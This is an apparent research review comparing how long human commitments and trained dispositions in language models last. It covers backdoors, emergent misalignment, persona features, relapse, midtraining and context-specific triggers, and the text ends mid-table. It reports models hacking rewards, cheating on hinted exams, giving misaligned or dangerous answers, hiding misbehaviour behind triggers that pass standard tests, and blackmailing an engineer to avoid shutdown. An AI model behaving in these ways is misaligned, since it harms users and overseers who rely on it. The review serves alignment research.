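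A backdoor affects a model's behavior on only one kind of input, whereas a commitment such as a religious faith affects what a person does in many situations. This narrowness could make a backdoor last longer than a broad disposition, because ordinary training never includes the trigger, while a model that was rude to everyone would be corrected on every example. It could also make the backdoor more fragile, because nothing else in the model depends on it. Since these effects are opposed, how long a backdoor lasts gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on how long a broad commitment would last.

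Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* warns that planted behaviours may be shallow, because simple probes can detect sleeper agents and ordinary training can remove backdoors from small ones. It proposes studying habits that are already deeply ingrained in models, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. Researchers would train a model on a few caught examples and check whether it gave up reward hacking generally or only in similar cases.

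The limited evidence on more natural behaviours weakly supports the same conclusion. In a comment on their own study, Basani and colleagues reported testing a model taught the false belief that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal in 2024. Ordinary Alpaca training reduced its expression of this belief from 77% to 29%, a smaller drop than the one from 82% to 8% for hidden instructions. The two behaviours were in different base models, which could explain the difference. In the study of 15 backdoors, triggers that openly asked for the behaviour, such as "Please mention cats", also outlasted arbitrary ones. A meaningful trigger that only hinted at the behaviour had no clear advantage.

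Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* compares training a behaviour directly into a model with forcing someone to profess a religion, since such a person is probably quite different from one who freely believes. The team found that many models with planted behaviours had less consistent preferences and followed instructions less well than the models they came from. Some also repeated their training material for no reason. In one group of models, 15% of answers mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents.

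Critics replied that much of this was harmless or expected. A model trained to write poetically will do worse on tests of following exact instructions, and a developer of some of the models said their broken reasoning probably came from a deliberate change in the training format. The repeated training material is harder to dismiss, because a disposition that developed naturally would not come with a set of fictional documents.

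A backdoor may be more like the residue of a commitment that a person has given up than like the commitment itself. A backdoor and a former white supremacist's reaction to an old song both stay unnoticed until a cue sets them off, and the model or person can behave normally the rest of the time. However, the person's reaction is left over from a full commitment, which the backdoored model never had.

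## Broad misalignment from narrow fine-tuning: reversal, relapse and internal traces

Emergent misalignment resembles a commitment such as a religious faith more than a backdoor does, because it affects a model's answers on many subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Although the training data had nothing to do with politics or medicine, the model afterwards praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

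### Why it resembles a change of character

The effect seems to depend on the kind of author the answers imply, since the code alone doesn't explain it. When Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure answers but changed the users' requests to give a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, the model stayed well behaved on their tests.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) builds an explanation on this idea. A model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of people, including bad ones. If further training rewards bad answers, the easiest adjustment may be to strengthen a character who would give them, and that character also behaves badly on other subjects. When OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for insecure code, the model's written reasoning occasionally mentioned a "bad boy persona".

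The resemblance to a conversion is limited because the fine-tuned models give misaligned answers only some of the time, while a convert would usually express a new faith more consistently. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of responses to eight selected questions, but in only 6% of responses to a broader set of 48.

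The training method can affect whether the change happens at all. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on the insecure code. With a low-rank adapter, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they updated all the weights. They suggest that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn only the coding habit, while a low-rank adapter reduces its training error more easily by strengthening a whole character. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, however, did cause broad misalignment, at a rate of about 22%.

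It is also hard to identify a moment when the misalignment consolidates. Earlier work had reported an abrupt internal shift during training, but *An Emergent Mirage* found no consistent link between such shifts and misbehaviour. Nadaf found that the first update on insecure code pushed the model slightly towards misaligned answers, and did so more strongly than the same code with an educational purpose. The size of this first push predicted fairly well which questions' answers would later shift most, but much of that was because the answers to some questions shift more easily under any training, good or bad.

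### How quickly GPT-4o recovered

Wang and colleagues tested how much training on good examples it would take to undo the change. They started with a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which gave misaligned answers to 44 test questions roughly 15% of the time. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. They then trained the model on either secure code or correct health advice, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, the misalignment rate was 0.1% with secure code (a single ambiguous answer) and 0.5% with health advice.

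The reported sample counts differ. Thirty-five steps of four examples each make 140, but the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another. OpenAI's shorter account reports 0% misalignment after 30 steps and 120 examples. On any of these counts, reversing the change took only 2% to 3% as many examples as causing it.

The difference is much smaller in updates. Wang and colleagues normally used 64 examples per update, so the bad training would have taken

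6,000 / 64 ≈ 94 updates

compared with 30 to 35 for the reversal. Updates may be the fairer unit, because with the kind of optimiser Luo and colleagues studied, each update moves a weight by about the same amount however many examples go into it. If both rounds used the same learning rate, re-alignment was about three times quicker than misalignment, rather than thirty to fifty times.

Some effects also lasted longer than the main score suggests. Wang and colleagues tried a wider set of 179 questions, and every kind of misbehaviour became less common during the good training. But some took far more than 35 steps to fade, and some were still above their normal level after 180 steps.

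### What stayed inside the model

Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns called features. They picked out features that became more active after bad training, then strengthened or weakened each one. The most influential feature normally responds to quotations from villains and other morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it made misaligned versions of the model behave better.

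In the model trained on correct health advice, the toxic persona feature became less active but stayed above its original level, even though misalignment had almost disappeared. The feature's activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although misaligned answers didn't appear until at least 25% were bad for health advice, and at least 75% for code.

A small amount of leftover activity may be harmless, or it could make the model easier to misalign a second time. Testing this would require retraining the model on bad examples.

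Similar features exist in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Weakening a single feature in one of the models lowered its rate to about 1%.

They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same content did. Training on stories about villains may not be enough, and a model may have to be trained to answer as a villain. The result could also depend on how machine-written text is phrased.

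Emergent misalignment also weakens some features. Vetter and colleagues found that features connected with refusing harmful requests, showing empathy and being an assistant became less active, and that strengthening them again could re-align a model. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also reports that strengthening features weakened by bad training could re-align a model, but many of the features that did this best did little to misalign the original model when researchers weakened them. Losing the helpful character seems to be part of the change but not enough to cause it.

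This may help explain why re-alignment is so quick. The helpful character is weaker after bad training, but it still exists, so a few good examples may only have to restore it. Barker's converts similarly had an earlier identity to return to.

### Blocking the persona, or cutting it out afterwards

If bad training works by strengthening a character that already exists, blocking that character should prevent the misalignment. Nadaf tested this on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Before any bad training, the model read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of them as careful. Any difference in its internal activity therefore had to come from the description. Across four unrelated subjects, including medicine and computer code, these differences lay largely in the same few directions, which Nadaf calls the persona subspace.

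Nadaf then removed the subspace from the model's activity throughout a round of training on bad advice. If h is the list of 5,120 numbers that describes the activity at one point in the model, and v is a direction of length one, removing that direction means replacing h with

h − (h · v)v

The term in brackets measures how much of h points along v. The misalignment rate was 27.7% in ordinary training, 27.5% with a random subspace of the same size blocked, and 0.0% with the subspace itself blocked. When Nadaf added the subspace to the activity of a model with no bad training, the model gave misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

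However, the blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on. Its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. A model that had learned nothing from the bad examples would also have shown no broad misalignment, so the 0.0% is weaker evidence for the block than it appears. Nadaf acknowledges that the block may have removed the model's ability to portray a bad character at all.

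Removing the subspace had much less effect on a model that was already misaligned. When Nadaf removed it only while such a model was answering, misalignment fell by about 36%. In a similar test, Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment from 21% to 10% by removing a single persona direction. Either misalignment that has already formed also works through other parts of the model, or removal is less effective after training.

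Nadaf made three attempts to remove the disposition permanently by editing the weights after training:

- One edit tried to remove the disposition while keeping the model's ability to portray a bad character on request. It damaged that ability at least as much as it reduced the misalignment.
- Another subtracted the persona part of the weight changes that bad training had made. That part was only about 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it did not reduce the misalignment.
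- The last edit cleared the subspace from the weights that write into the model's internal activity. Artificially adding the persona pattern still produced the misaligned tendency at the same dose as in an unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the pattern again, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit had supposedly cleared.

These failures don't show that the disposition is permanent. All three edits used the same method to locate the persona in the weights, and the weights it identified had almost no overlap with the directions responsible for misalignment. Nadaf also judged the edits by the probabilities the model gave to prewritten good and bad answers, without checking what it wrote freely. Ordinary retraining doesn't require locating the persona first, because the gradient determines which weights change. That may be why a few dozen updates worked on GPT-4o, although nobody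 has compared the two approaches on the same model.

Pushing a model away from the persona during training can even increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training a Qwen model on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. A push in a random direction did not raise it. According to Nadaf, they explain the rise by saying that training compensates for the push. To reproduce the bad advice, the weights have to shift towards the persona, and that shift may remain after the push stops. Removing a direction completely leaves no push to compensate for, which may be why Nadaf's block did not have this effect.

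### Training a model to be bad, good and bad again

*An Emergent Mirage* tested whether re-alignment leaves a model easier or harder to corrupt than before, which a single successful re-alignment does not show. It used the same 14-billion-weight Qwen model as Nadaf. The researchers trained the model on risky answers to 6,000 questions about money, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky answers again.

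In the first results, misalignment rose as soon as the risky training began and fell sharply within 40 safe examples. The model stayed aligned during the second round of risky training, so the correction seemed to have made it immune. Results were similar with a very small adapter and a much larger one.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and repeated the experiment with safe answers of about the same length. This time the second round of risky training did misalign the model, so the immunity had come from the difference in length. They also report that the very rapid re-alignment largely disappeared. Tests with medical advice showed similar trends.

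The paper does not establish why length had this effect. Longer answers contain more tokens, so 40 long examples may provide more training than 40 short ones. The model may also have learned to associate good behaviour with a long, careful style of answer.

The result is a reason for caution about GPT-4o's recovery, but it doesn't disprove that recovery. Nadaf points out that the unequal lengths were in safe answers this team had generated for its own experiment, so the data behind earlier findings may not have the same problem. The experiment does show that a model can lose this disposition and acquire it again. Nothing in the corrected version suggests that repetition makes the disposition more entrenched, although the experiment covered only three rounds on one model.

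### Which corrections last

The method of correction may matter as much as the amount. He, Jiang and colleagues, in *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, compared several methods on the cheating models, which had learned to choose a wrong exam answer when the prompt contained a hint. (Some figures differ slightly from those in another version of the paper.)

Supervised fine-tuning gave the model honest answers to imitate. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question and a grader scores each one. The training then makes an answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the others:

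advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes eight answers. Six cheat and score 0, and two are honest and score 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each honest answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each cheating answer has an advantage of about −0.6, so honest answers become more likely.

PEARL, the researchers' own method, adds to GRPO by having the model practise recovering after it has begun to cheat, which it would rarely do if it always started an answer from the beginning. The researchers first save answers in which the model misbehaved. During training, the model sometimes has to continue from the middle of one of these answers, and the grader scores only the continuation.

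Before learning to cheat, GPT-OSS-20B switched to the planted answer 26.1% of the time and Qwen3-4B 19.8% of the time. After learning to cheat, but before correction, both switched a little over 70% of the time. After each correction, He and colleagues trained the models on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to cheating.

| Method | GPT-OSS-20B after correction | GPT-OSS-20B after unrelated training | Qwen3-4B after correction | Qwen3-4B after unrelated training |
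|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.0% | 11.5% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| GRPO | 6.3% | 12.7% | 79.1% | 4.9% |
| PEARL | 1.7% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 3.8% |

PEARL has the lowest rate in every column. The apparent relapses are small, however, and based on few questions, and no model returned even to its original level of cheating. GPT-OSS-20B answered about 116 of the 200 test questions correctly without a hint, and only those count, so its rise from 6.0% to 11.5% is a change from 7 questions to about 12, which could easily be due to chance. PEARL's advantage over supervised fine-tuning after the unrelated training, about 4 questions compared with 12, is harder to attribute to chance.

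He and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the model's error on bad examples. It reduced cheating in Qwen3-4B to 0.3%, but the model then correctly answered only 0.3% of the questions that came with hints, so the low cheating rate means very little.

The methods differed more on emergent misalignment. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers were misaligned, then corrected it with 500 general safety examples. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate to 3.6%, GRPO to under 1% and PEARL to about zero. When they trained the corrected models on insecure code again, the supervised model's rate rose to 9.6% after 500 examples and 17.4% after 6,000. The GRPO model's rate was still below 1% after 6,000 examples and reached 3.2% after 18,000, while the PEARL model's stayed near zero throughout.

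Even the weakest of these corrections left some resistance. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on all 6,000 insecure examples, 29.5% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of bad training after a supervised correction produced 17.4%. As with the cheating habit, this slower return suggests that the correction did more than hide the disposition. PEARL's near-zero rates are stronger evidence of resistance, although the model could have learned to resist bad training while keeping some trace of the old disposition.

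However, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL when the researchers gave Qwen3-4B larger amounts of renewed training in cheating. They suggest that supervised examples are especially effective against a narrow cue when they target it directly.

### Why supervised fine-tuning sometimes comes out ahead

In related experiments on models with 3 to 20 billion weights, the methods ranked in nearly the opposite order. Supervised fine-tuning cut cheating by 63% to 95% in every model and with every type of hint. GRPO did not reduce cheating in Qwen3-4B and barely reduced it in GPT-OSS-20B. In a small Llama model, it worked well from some random starting points and failed completely from others.

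The main reason is how consistently the models cheated. In these experiments they cheated almost every time, so all the answers in a GRPO group usually had the same score. Every answer then equals the group average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If a model cheats on a share p of its attempts at a question, the chance that all eight answers in a group cheat is

p⁸

This is about 6% when p is 0.70 and about 92% when p is 0.99. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because it provides honest answers even if the model would never write one.

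GRPO's failure on Qwen3-4B in the table fits this account only in part. The model cheated about as often on average as GPT-OSS-20B, which GRPO corrected without trouble. But an average of 72% could come from a mix of questions where the model always cheats and questions where it never does, and it would learn nothing from either kind. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, GRPO reduced cheating to 1.2%.

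The two sets of experiments also differed in how closely the correction matched the original bad training. Supervised fine-tuning did best where both used the same kind of question and hint. In the test of emergent misalignment, He and colleagues had no such hint, so they used general safety examples, and the correction from supervised fine-tuning lasted least well. Developers can therefore rely on supervised fine-tuning more when they know exactly what went wrong.

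Later training also changed cheating in opposite directions across the experiments, but both changes brought the models closer to the rate of a model never taught to cheat. In GPT-OSS-20B, where He and colleagues had pushed cheating far below that rate, it rose a little after training on unrelated reasoning examples. Cheating fell in the related experiments after ordinary supervised training on exam questions, as most of those models were still above that rate.

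### Misalignment that appears only in particular contexts

All these results depend on testing the model with the right prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its bad training data.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Four-fifths were ordinary recipes without fish, and the rest were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when the user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

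The effect was larger with insecure code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful chat examples, then tested it with and without an instruction to format its answers as Python code. When 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its ordinary answers were misaligned, compared with 25% of its answers in the code format. Even with 20% insecure code, 22% of its answers in the code format were misaligned.

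Good training after the bad worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful chat examples. Afterwards, 0.41% of its answers in the code format were misaligned, ten times the rate without that format. This is about 10 of 2,400 answers, from three versions of the model that each answered eight questions 100 times. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

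The order of training probably makes this difference because a mixture contains both good and bad examples throughout. The model can fit both only by behaving differently in different contexts, so it learns to tell the contexts apart. When the good examples come last, fitting the current data no longer requires that distinction, and most of the misbehaviour fades even in the context where the model learned it.

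Emergent misalignment was also easier to remove than most of the backdoors in the replication of *Sleeper Agents*. This is probably because an emergently misaligned model makes mistakes on ordinary questions, so training on good examples corrects those mistakes directly.

A method meant to prevent misalignment can create new triggers. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the behaviour look expected, so the model has less reason to adopt a bad character. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on a set of examples that included 90 answers matching facts about Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those examples. The researchers then trained models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".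 Most of these models gave that name nearly every time they received the instruction, but almost never without it. They also often gave the name when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

Inoculation worked better when a model was trained on answers it had written itself. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the prompt repeated the training instruction, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. With its own answers as training data, similar or opposite instructions no longer triggered any misaligned answers.

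Bonnie, the former white supremacist, also behaved normally until a restaurant got her order wrong and she gave a Nazi salute. Nobody could have predicted that trigger. The model researchers could find triggers more easily because they knew what the bad examples looked like and could write prompts to match. A developer whose training data contains a few bad examples by accident would have to guess which prompts to try.

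## Values taught before post-training: what later training overrides

Researchers planted the backdoors and the bad advice in models that had already finished pretraining. A value learned earlier, from far more text, might be harder to remove. Most tests of this idea use midtraining, which comes after pretraining but before post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. In midtraining, the model trains on memos, news articles, stories and other documents about a value, rather than on sample conversations.

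### The argument for starting early

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers teach skills and values in the wrong order. A model learns most of its reasoning in pretraining, from text by a huge mix of authors. Developers add values afterwards, and only superficially, so a clever prompt or a little fine-tuning can bypass them.

One proposal is to rewrite the pretraining text so that the model learns values from the first token. A single narrator, "I", would read *Moby Dick*, learn about forestry from a kind grandfather, and learn simple ideas about honesty before facing difficult dilemmas. Because the model would learn every skill together with the same values, it should be hard for later training to remove one without the other.

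This proposal includes no experiment, and the only encouraging result it cites comes from a 2023 study of pretraining with human preferences. It also relies on a comparison with raising a child, which is weak support because most of the first children raised in the Unification Church left it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, adding documents about AI systems behaving well to one model's training text, where they made up about 1% of the total. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. Before post-training, the model without the extra documents chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the model with them did so 9% of the time. After identical post-training on about two million conversations, the rates were 34% and 9% when the prompt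 told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

Two of their other results fit the proposal less well. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training before post-training gave most of the benefit, so starting from the first token may not matter much. Another model was trained on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly, which raised its rate to 51%. After post-training, it behaved better than the ordinary model, which would be unexpected if the effects of early training simply lasted.

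### Elasticity: why early training might win

An earlier theory also predicts that pretraining should be hard to override. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic, meaning they tend to move back towards what they learned in pretraining.

Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. Reducing prediction error is therefore the same as compressing the text better. A model has limited capacity, so if it has to compress several datasets together, it does best by favouring the largest. Under some simplifying assumptions, Ji and colleagues derive what happens when a little new data disturbs the model:

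loss of fit to a dataset × size of that dataset ≈ constant

If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as post-training, further training would do about 1,000 times as much damage to what the model learned in post-training as to what it learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further when pulled.

"Language Models Resist Alignment" tests two predictions. The first, called resistance, is that a model is easier to move back towards its earlier state than away from it. The researchers fine-tuned three Llama models and saved copies at three points. They then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers (backward) and earlier copies on later copies' answers (forward). Training error was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, but sometimes only barely (0.1719 compared with 0.1721). The error may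 also be lower just because a less-trained copy's answers are easier to predict.

The second prediction, rebound, is that a model reverts faster the further post-training has moved it. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. Models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues did not test elasticity across a full course of pretraining and post-training.

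### A charter, a profit motive and 164 examples

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested midtraining directly against later examples. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. A dispatcher can maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew, or follow a charter that considers crews' skills, favours those that have had fewer voyages that year, and never mentions cost.

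The main experiment used GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights. One version had midtraining on 190 million tokens about the charter, another on the same amount about profit, and a control on unrelated text. All three then had general training as assistants, followed by training on 8,192 examples of assignments. In these examples, the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice, so either could explain every answer. Baines and colleagues then tested the models on cases where the two motives led to different choices.

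Midtraining alone had a modest effect. Before training on the 8,192 ambiguous examples, the charter model chose the charter's crew 33% of the time and the cheapest crew 14% of the time, and many of its answers were unusable. After that training, it followed the charter 90% of the time. The midtraining documents seem to have worked mainly by determining what the model learned from the later examples.

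Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases that clearly favoured one motive. The table gives the share of choices that followed the charter, then the share that maximised profit. The remaining answers named another crew or were unusable.

| Midtraining | Ambiguous examples only | 164 favour profit | 164 favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
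| Unrelated text | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
| Profit | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

The 164 profit examples reduced how often the charter model followed the charter from 90% to 13%, only 8 points above the control. Increasing midtraining to a billion tokens raised this final rate only to 17%.

So few examples were probably enough because only those 164 distinguished the motives, and they all favoured profit. A model that switched from following the charter to maximising profit would still get the other 8,028 right, just as a model that switched to "use English" still got every English-tagged prompt right. In another test, a tenth of the examples favoured each motive, and this removed most of the effect of midtraining in both directions.

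In the reverse case, 164 examples favouring the charter had a smaller effect, cutting the profit model's rate of maximising profit from 92% to 46%. Baines and colleagues call this a reversal too, but the model still favoured profit over the charter by 46% to 38%. The control's rate fell from 55% to 9%, so the profit model was 37 points above it both before and after. By that measure, the midtraining lost none of its effect. No other model showed much resistance to the conflicting examples, and most of the results come from a single training run, so this model's resistance may be due to chance.

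The conflicting examples also made the charter model more sensitive to price. After ambiguous examples, it kept choosing the charter's crew even as that crew became more expensive, but after the 164 profit examples, it followed the charter much less often as the extra cost rose.

### What the model says and what it does

The two charter models, with and without the profit examples, were so similar in conversation that a developer who only talked to them could not have told which one would choose the cheapest crew. They did about equally well on a quiz about the charter, recited its rules about equally often, and were about equally likely to favour rules over profit in everyday questions, such as whether to give an order to a cheaper supplier or to one that a fairness policy favoured. The model with the profit examples resembles people who leave a movement but keep its beliefs.

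Reinforcement learning produced a similar gap between words and actions. Baines and colleagues tried it on the ambiguous task with a different model, the 26-billion-weight Gemma 4. When answering without written reasoning, the model midtrained on the charter led the control by only 8% in following it, and both mostly chose the cheapest crew. The lead was larger with supervised fine-tuning (the paper reports 34%, but its full results imply 20 percentage points).

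When the model wrote out its reasoning, the lead was moderate before reinforcement learning and slightly smaller after it. The charter model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or ignored them.

Midtraining was also a weak way to teach rules that no later example demonstrated. In one test, the later examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew. On cases that depended on the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for the control.

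In a second invented world, models were trained on text about a fictional programming language called Python 4, then on examples that used four of its rules. During the second stage, GLM-4.5-Air's use of four other rules fell from about 75% to 50%. The examples never contradicted those rules, so a value can apparently fade just because later training concentrates on related behaviour.

### Compassion for animals

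Whether a midtrained value fades may also depend on the subject of the later training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) taught a small Llama model compassion for animals, a value that ordinary safety training rarely covers. A model trained on documents scored 76.8% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40.4% for one trained on questions and answers. After 5,000 unrelated training examples, the scores were 52.2% and 51.7%, so the documents' advantage disappeared even though they had supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens.

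*Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), a follow-up, compared later training on general helpfulness with later training on coding. It started with a Llama model that scored 60.2% after midtraining on compassion. A copy fine-tuned on 5,000 helpfulness examples fell to 35.7%, while a copy fine-tuned on 5,000 coding examples scored 65.2%, which was not significantly different from the starting score. Reinforcement learning on helpfulness also led to a lower score (15.4%) than reinforcement learning on coding (30.3%). These two scores come from a larger set of questions in several languages, so they are not comparable with the 60.2%.

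Seawell and colleagues suggest that coding examples interfere less with what the model has learned about moral questions because the two subjects have little in common. Helpfulness training may also encourage a model to agree with users, who seldom ask it to consider animals.

The lower score may not be entirely a loss of compassion. The helpfulness copy also did worse on an English test of general moral reasoning, falling from 58.0% to 46.4%, while the coding copy rose to 71.9%. It did worse, too, on questions that test whether a model limits its concern to beings that could plausibly be sentient, and a loss of compassion for animals alone should not have hurt those answers. Helpfulness training may have made its answers less thorough in general. Scores in the first study may also reflect more than compassion, since the model trained on questions and answers gained 11 points from later training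 unrelated to animals.

### Where early values lasted

Values taught in midtraining have lasted better when later training reinforced them. In a fictional test scenario, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the documents did not target blackmail.

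Kutasov and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller model, three of which had been trained on constitution documents. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, the versions that were better aligned at the start stayed better aligned throughout. But the reinforcement learning was also meant to make the models harmless, so it did not push against what the documents had taught. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewarded that.

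*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to keep the model from becoming broadly misaligned when it later learned to reward hack, but they did not.

Later training can also be unrelated to values. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model similar to o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on about 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI systems and another on the same amount about badly behaved ones, and skipped this stage for a third. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the versions still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original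 study. In tests of realistic conversations and of work with tools, the versions trained on good and bad documents showed no consistent difference.

In several conversation tests, both kinds of documents improved behaviour. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model. If so, some of the benefit of good documents in other studies may come from their subject rather than the values they teach.

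Li and colleagues reported in 2026 that midtraining can shape what a model learns from later examples, and can make it more resistant to examples that oppose its values. Baines and colleagues repeated both tests. In one, documents connected a liking for cream cheese with either affordability or America. Later examples taught the model to like cream cheese, and the researchers measured whether it also came to favour the connected value. The documents might have promoted that value by themselves, so Baines and colleagues calculated

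(effect of documents with later examples) − (effect of documents without them)

A positive result means the documents changed what the model learned from the examples. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero.

In the second test, the researchers trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on examples of good behaviour, some of which they replaced with bad ones. With no bad examples, the midtrained model misbehaved 6% of the time. With 2% bad examples, the rate was 31%, compared with 65% for a model without midtraining. With 20% bad examples, the midtrained model's rate reached 67%, about the same as before any of this training.

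This partial protection is much better than the charter model's. In Li's set-up, the other 98% of the examples taught good behaviour, whereas the charter model's other examples were neutral. An early value seems to need some support from later training when anything opposes it.

### Testing elasticity against the newer results

Some of this evidence supports Ji and colleagues. Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came mainly from pretraining. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, so when the model had to act on its own with tools, it fell back on fictional portrayals of AI. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. The rapid re-alignment of GPT-4o after narrow fine-tuning also looks like rebound.

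The charter experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory, because 164 profit examples overrode charter documents containing hundreds of times as much text. The control preferred profit to the charter by 55% to 37%, so a defender could reply that the examples only helped the model return to a preference from pretraining. But that preference was also easy to override, since 164 examples favouring the charter raised the control's rate of following it from 37% to 77%.

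Rebound also predicts that more training in a behaviour makes it quicker to undo, but backdoors in Llama 70B were generally harder to remove after more training.

One likely reason for these failures is that the compression argument treats all the training data as a single unordered collection. In practice, fine-tuning no longer includes the pretraining text, so even a large amount of early text cannot counteract later examples that contradict it.

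Aydin and colleagues could fairly object that none of these experiments tested their proposal. Tice and colleagues came closest, but they added separate documents about AI and left the rest of the pretraining text unchanged. Testing the proposal would require rewriting all the pretraining text around one set of values, then training the model on opposing examples and measuring whether its skills declined as the values weakened.

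## Where the human and model evidence agree and where the comparison fails

A trained value is only useful to a developer if it survives later training on other subjects. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested this on two versions of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Both had learned to answer in the light of a philosophy of impermanence, which should make a model less inclined to protect its own interests. One version had learned this from sample answers alone, while the other had midtraining on documents first. The researchers then trained both on everyday questions, with answers that Qwen itself had written, and measured self-interested misbehaviour such as murder in test scenarios:

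share of the value lost = (rate now − rate before the everyday training) / (original model's rate − rate before the everyday training)

At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of the value, and the midtrained version had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run. The everyday answers were also in Qwen's own style, so they may have pulled the model back towards its old behaviour. For a person, that would be more like moving back in with old friends than starting an unrelated job.

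### The four measures side by side

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without any intervention | About half of Barker's joiners left within two years | None, however long the wait |
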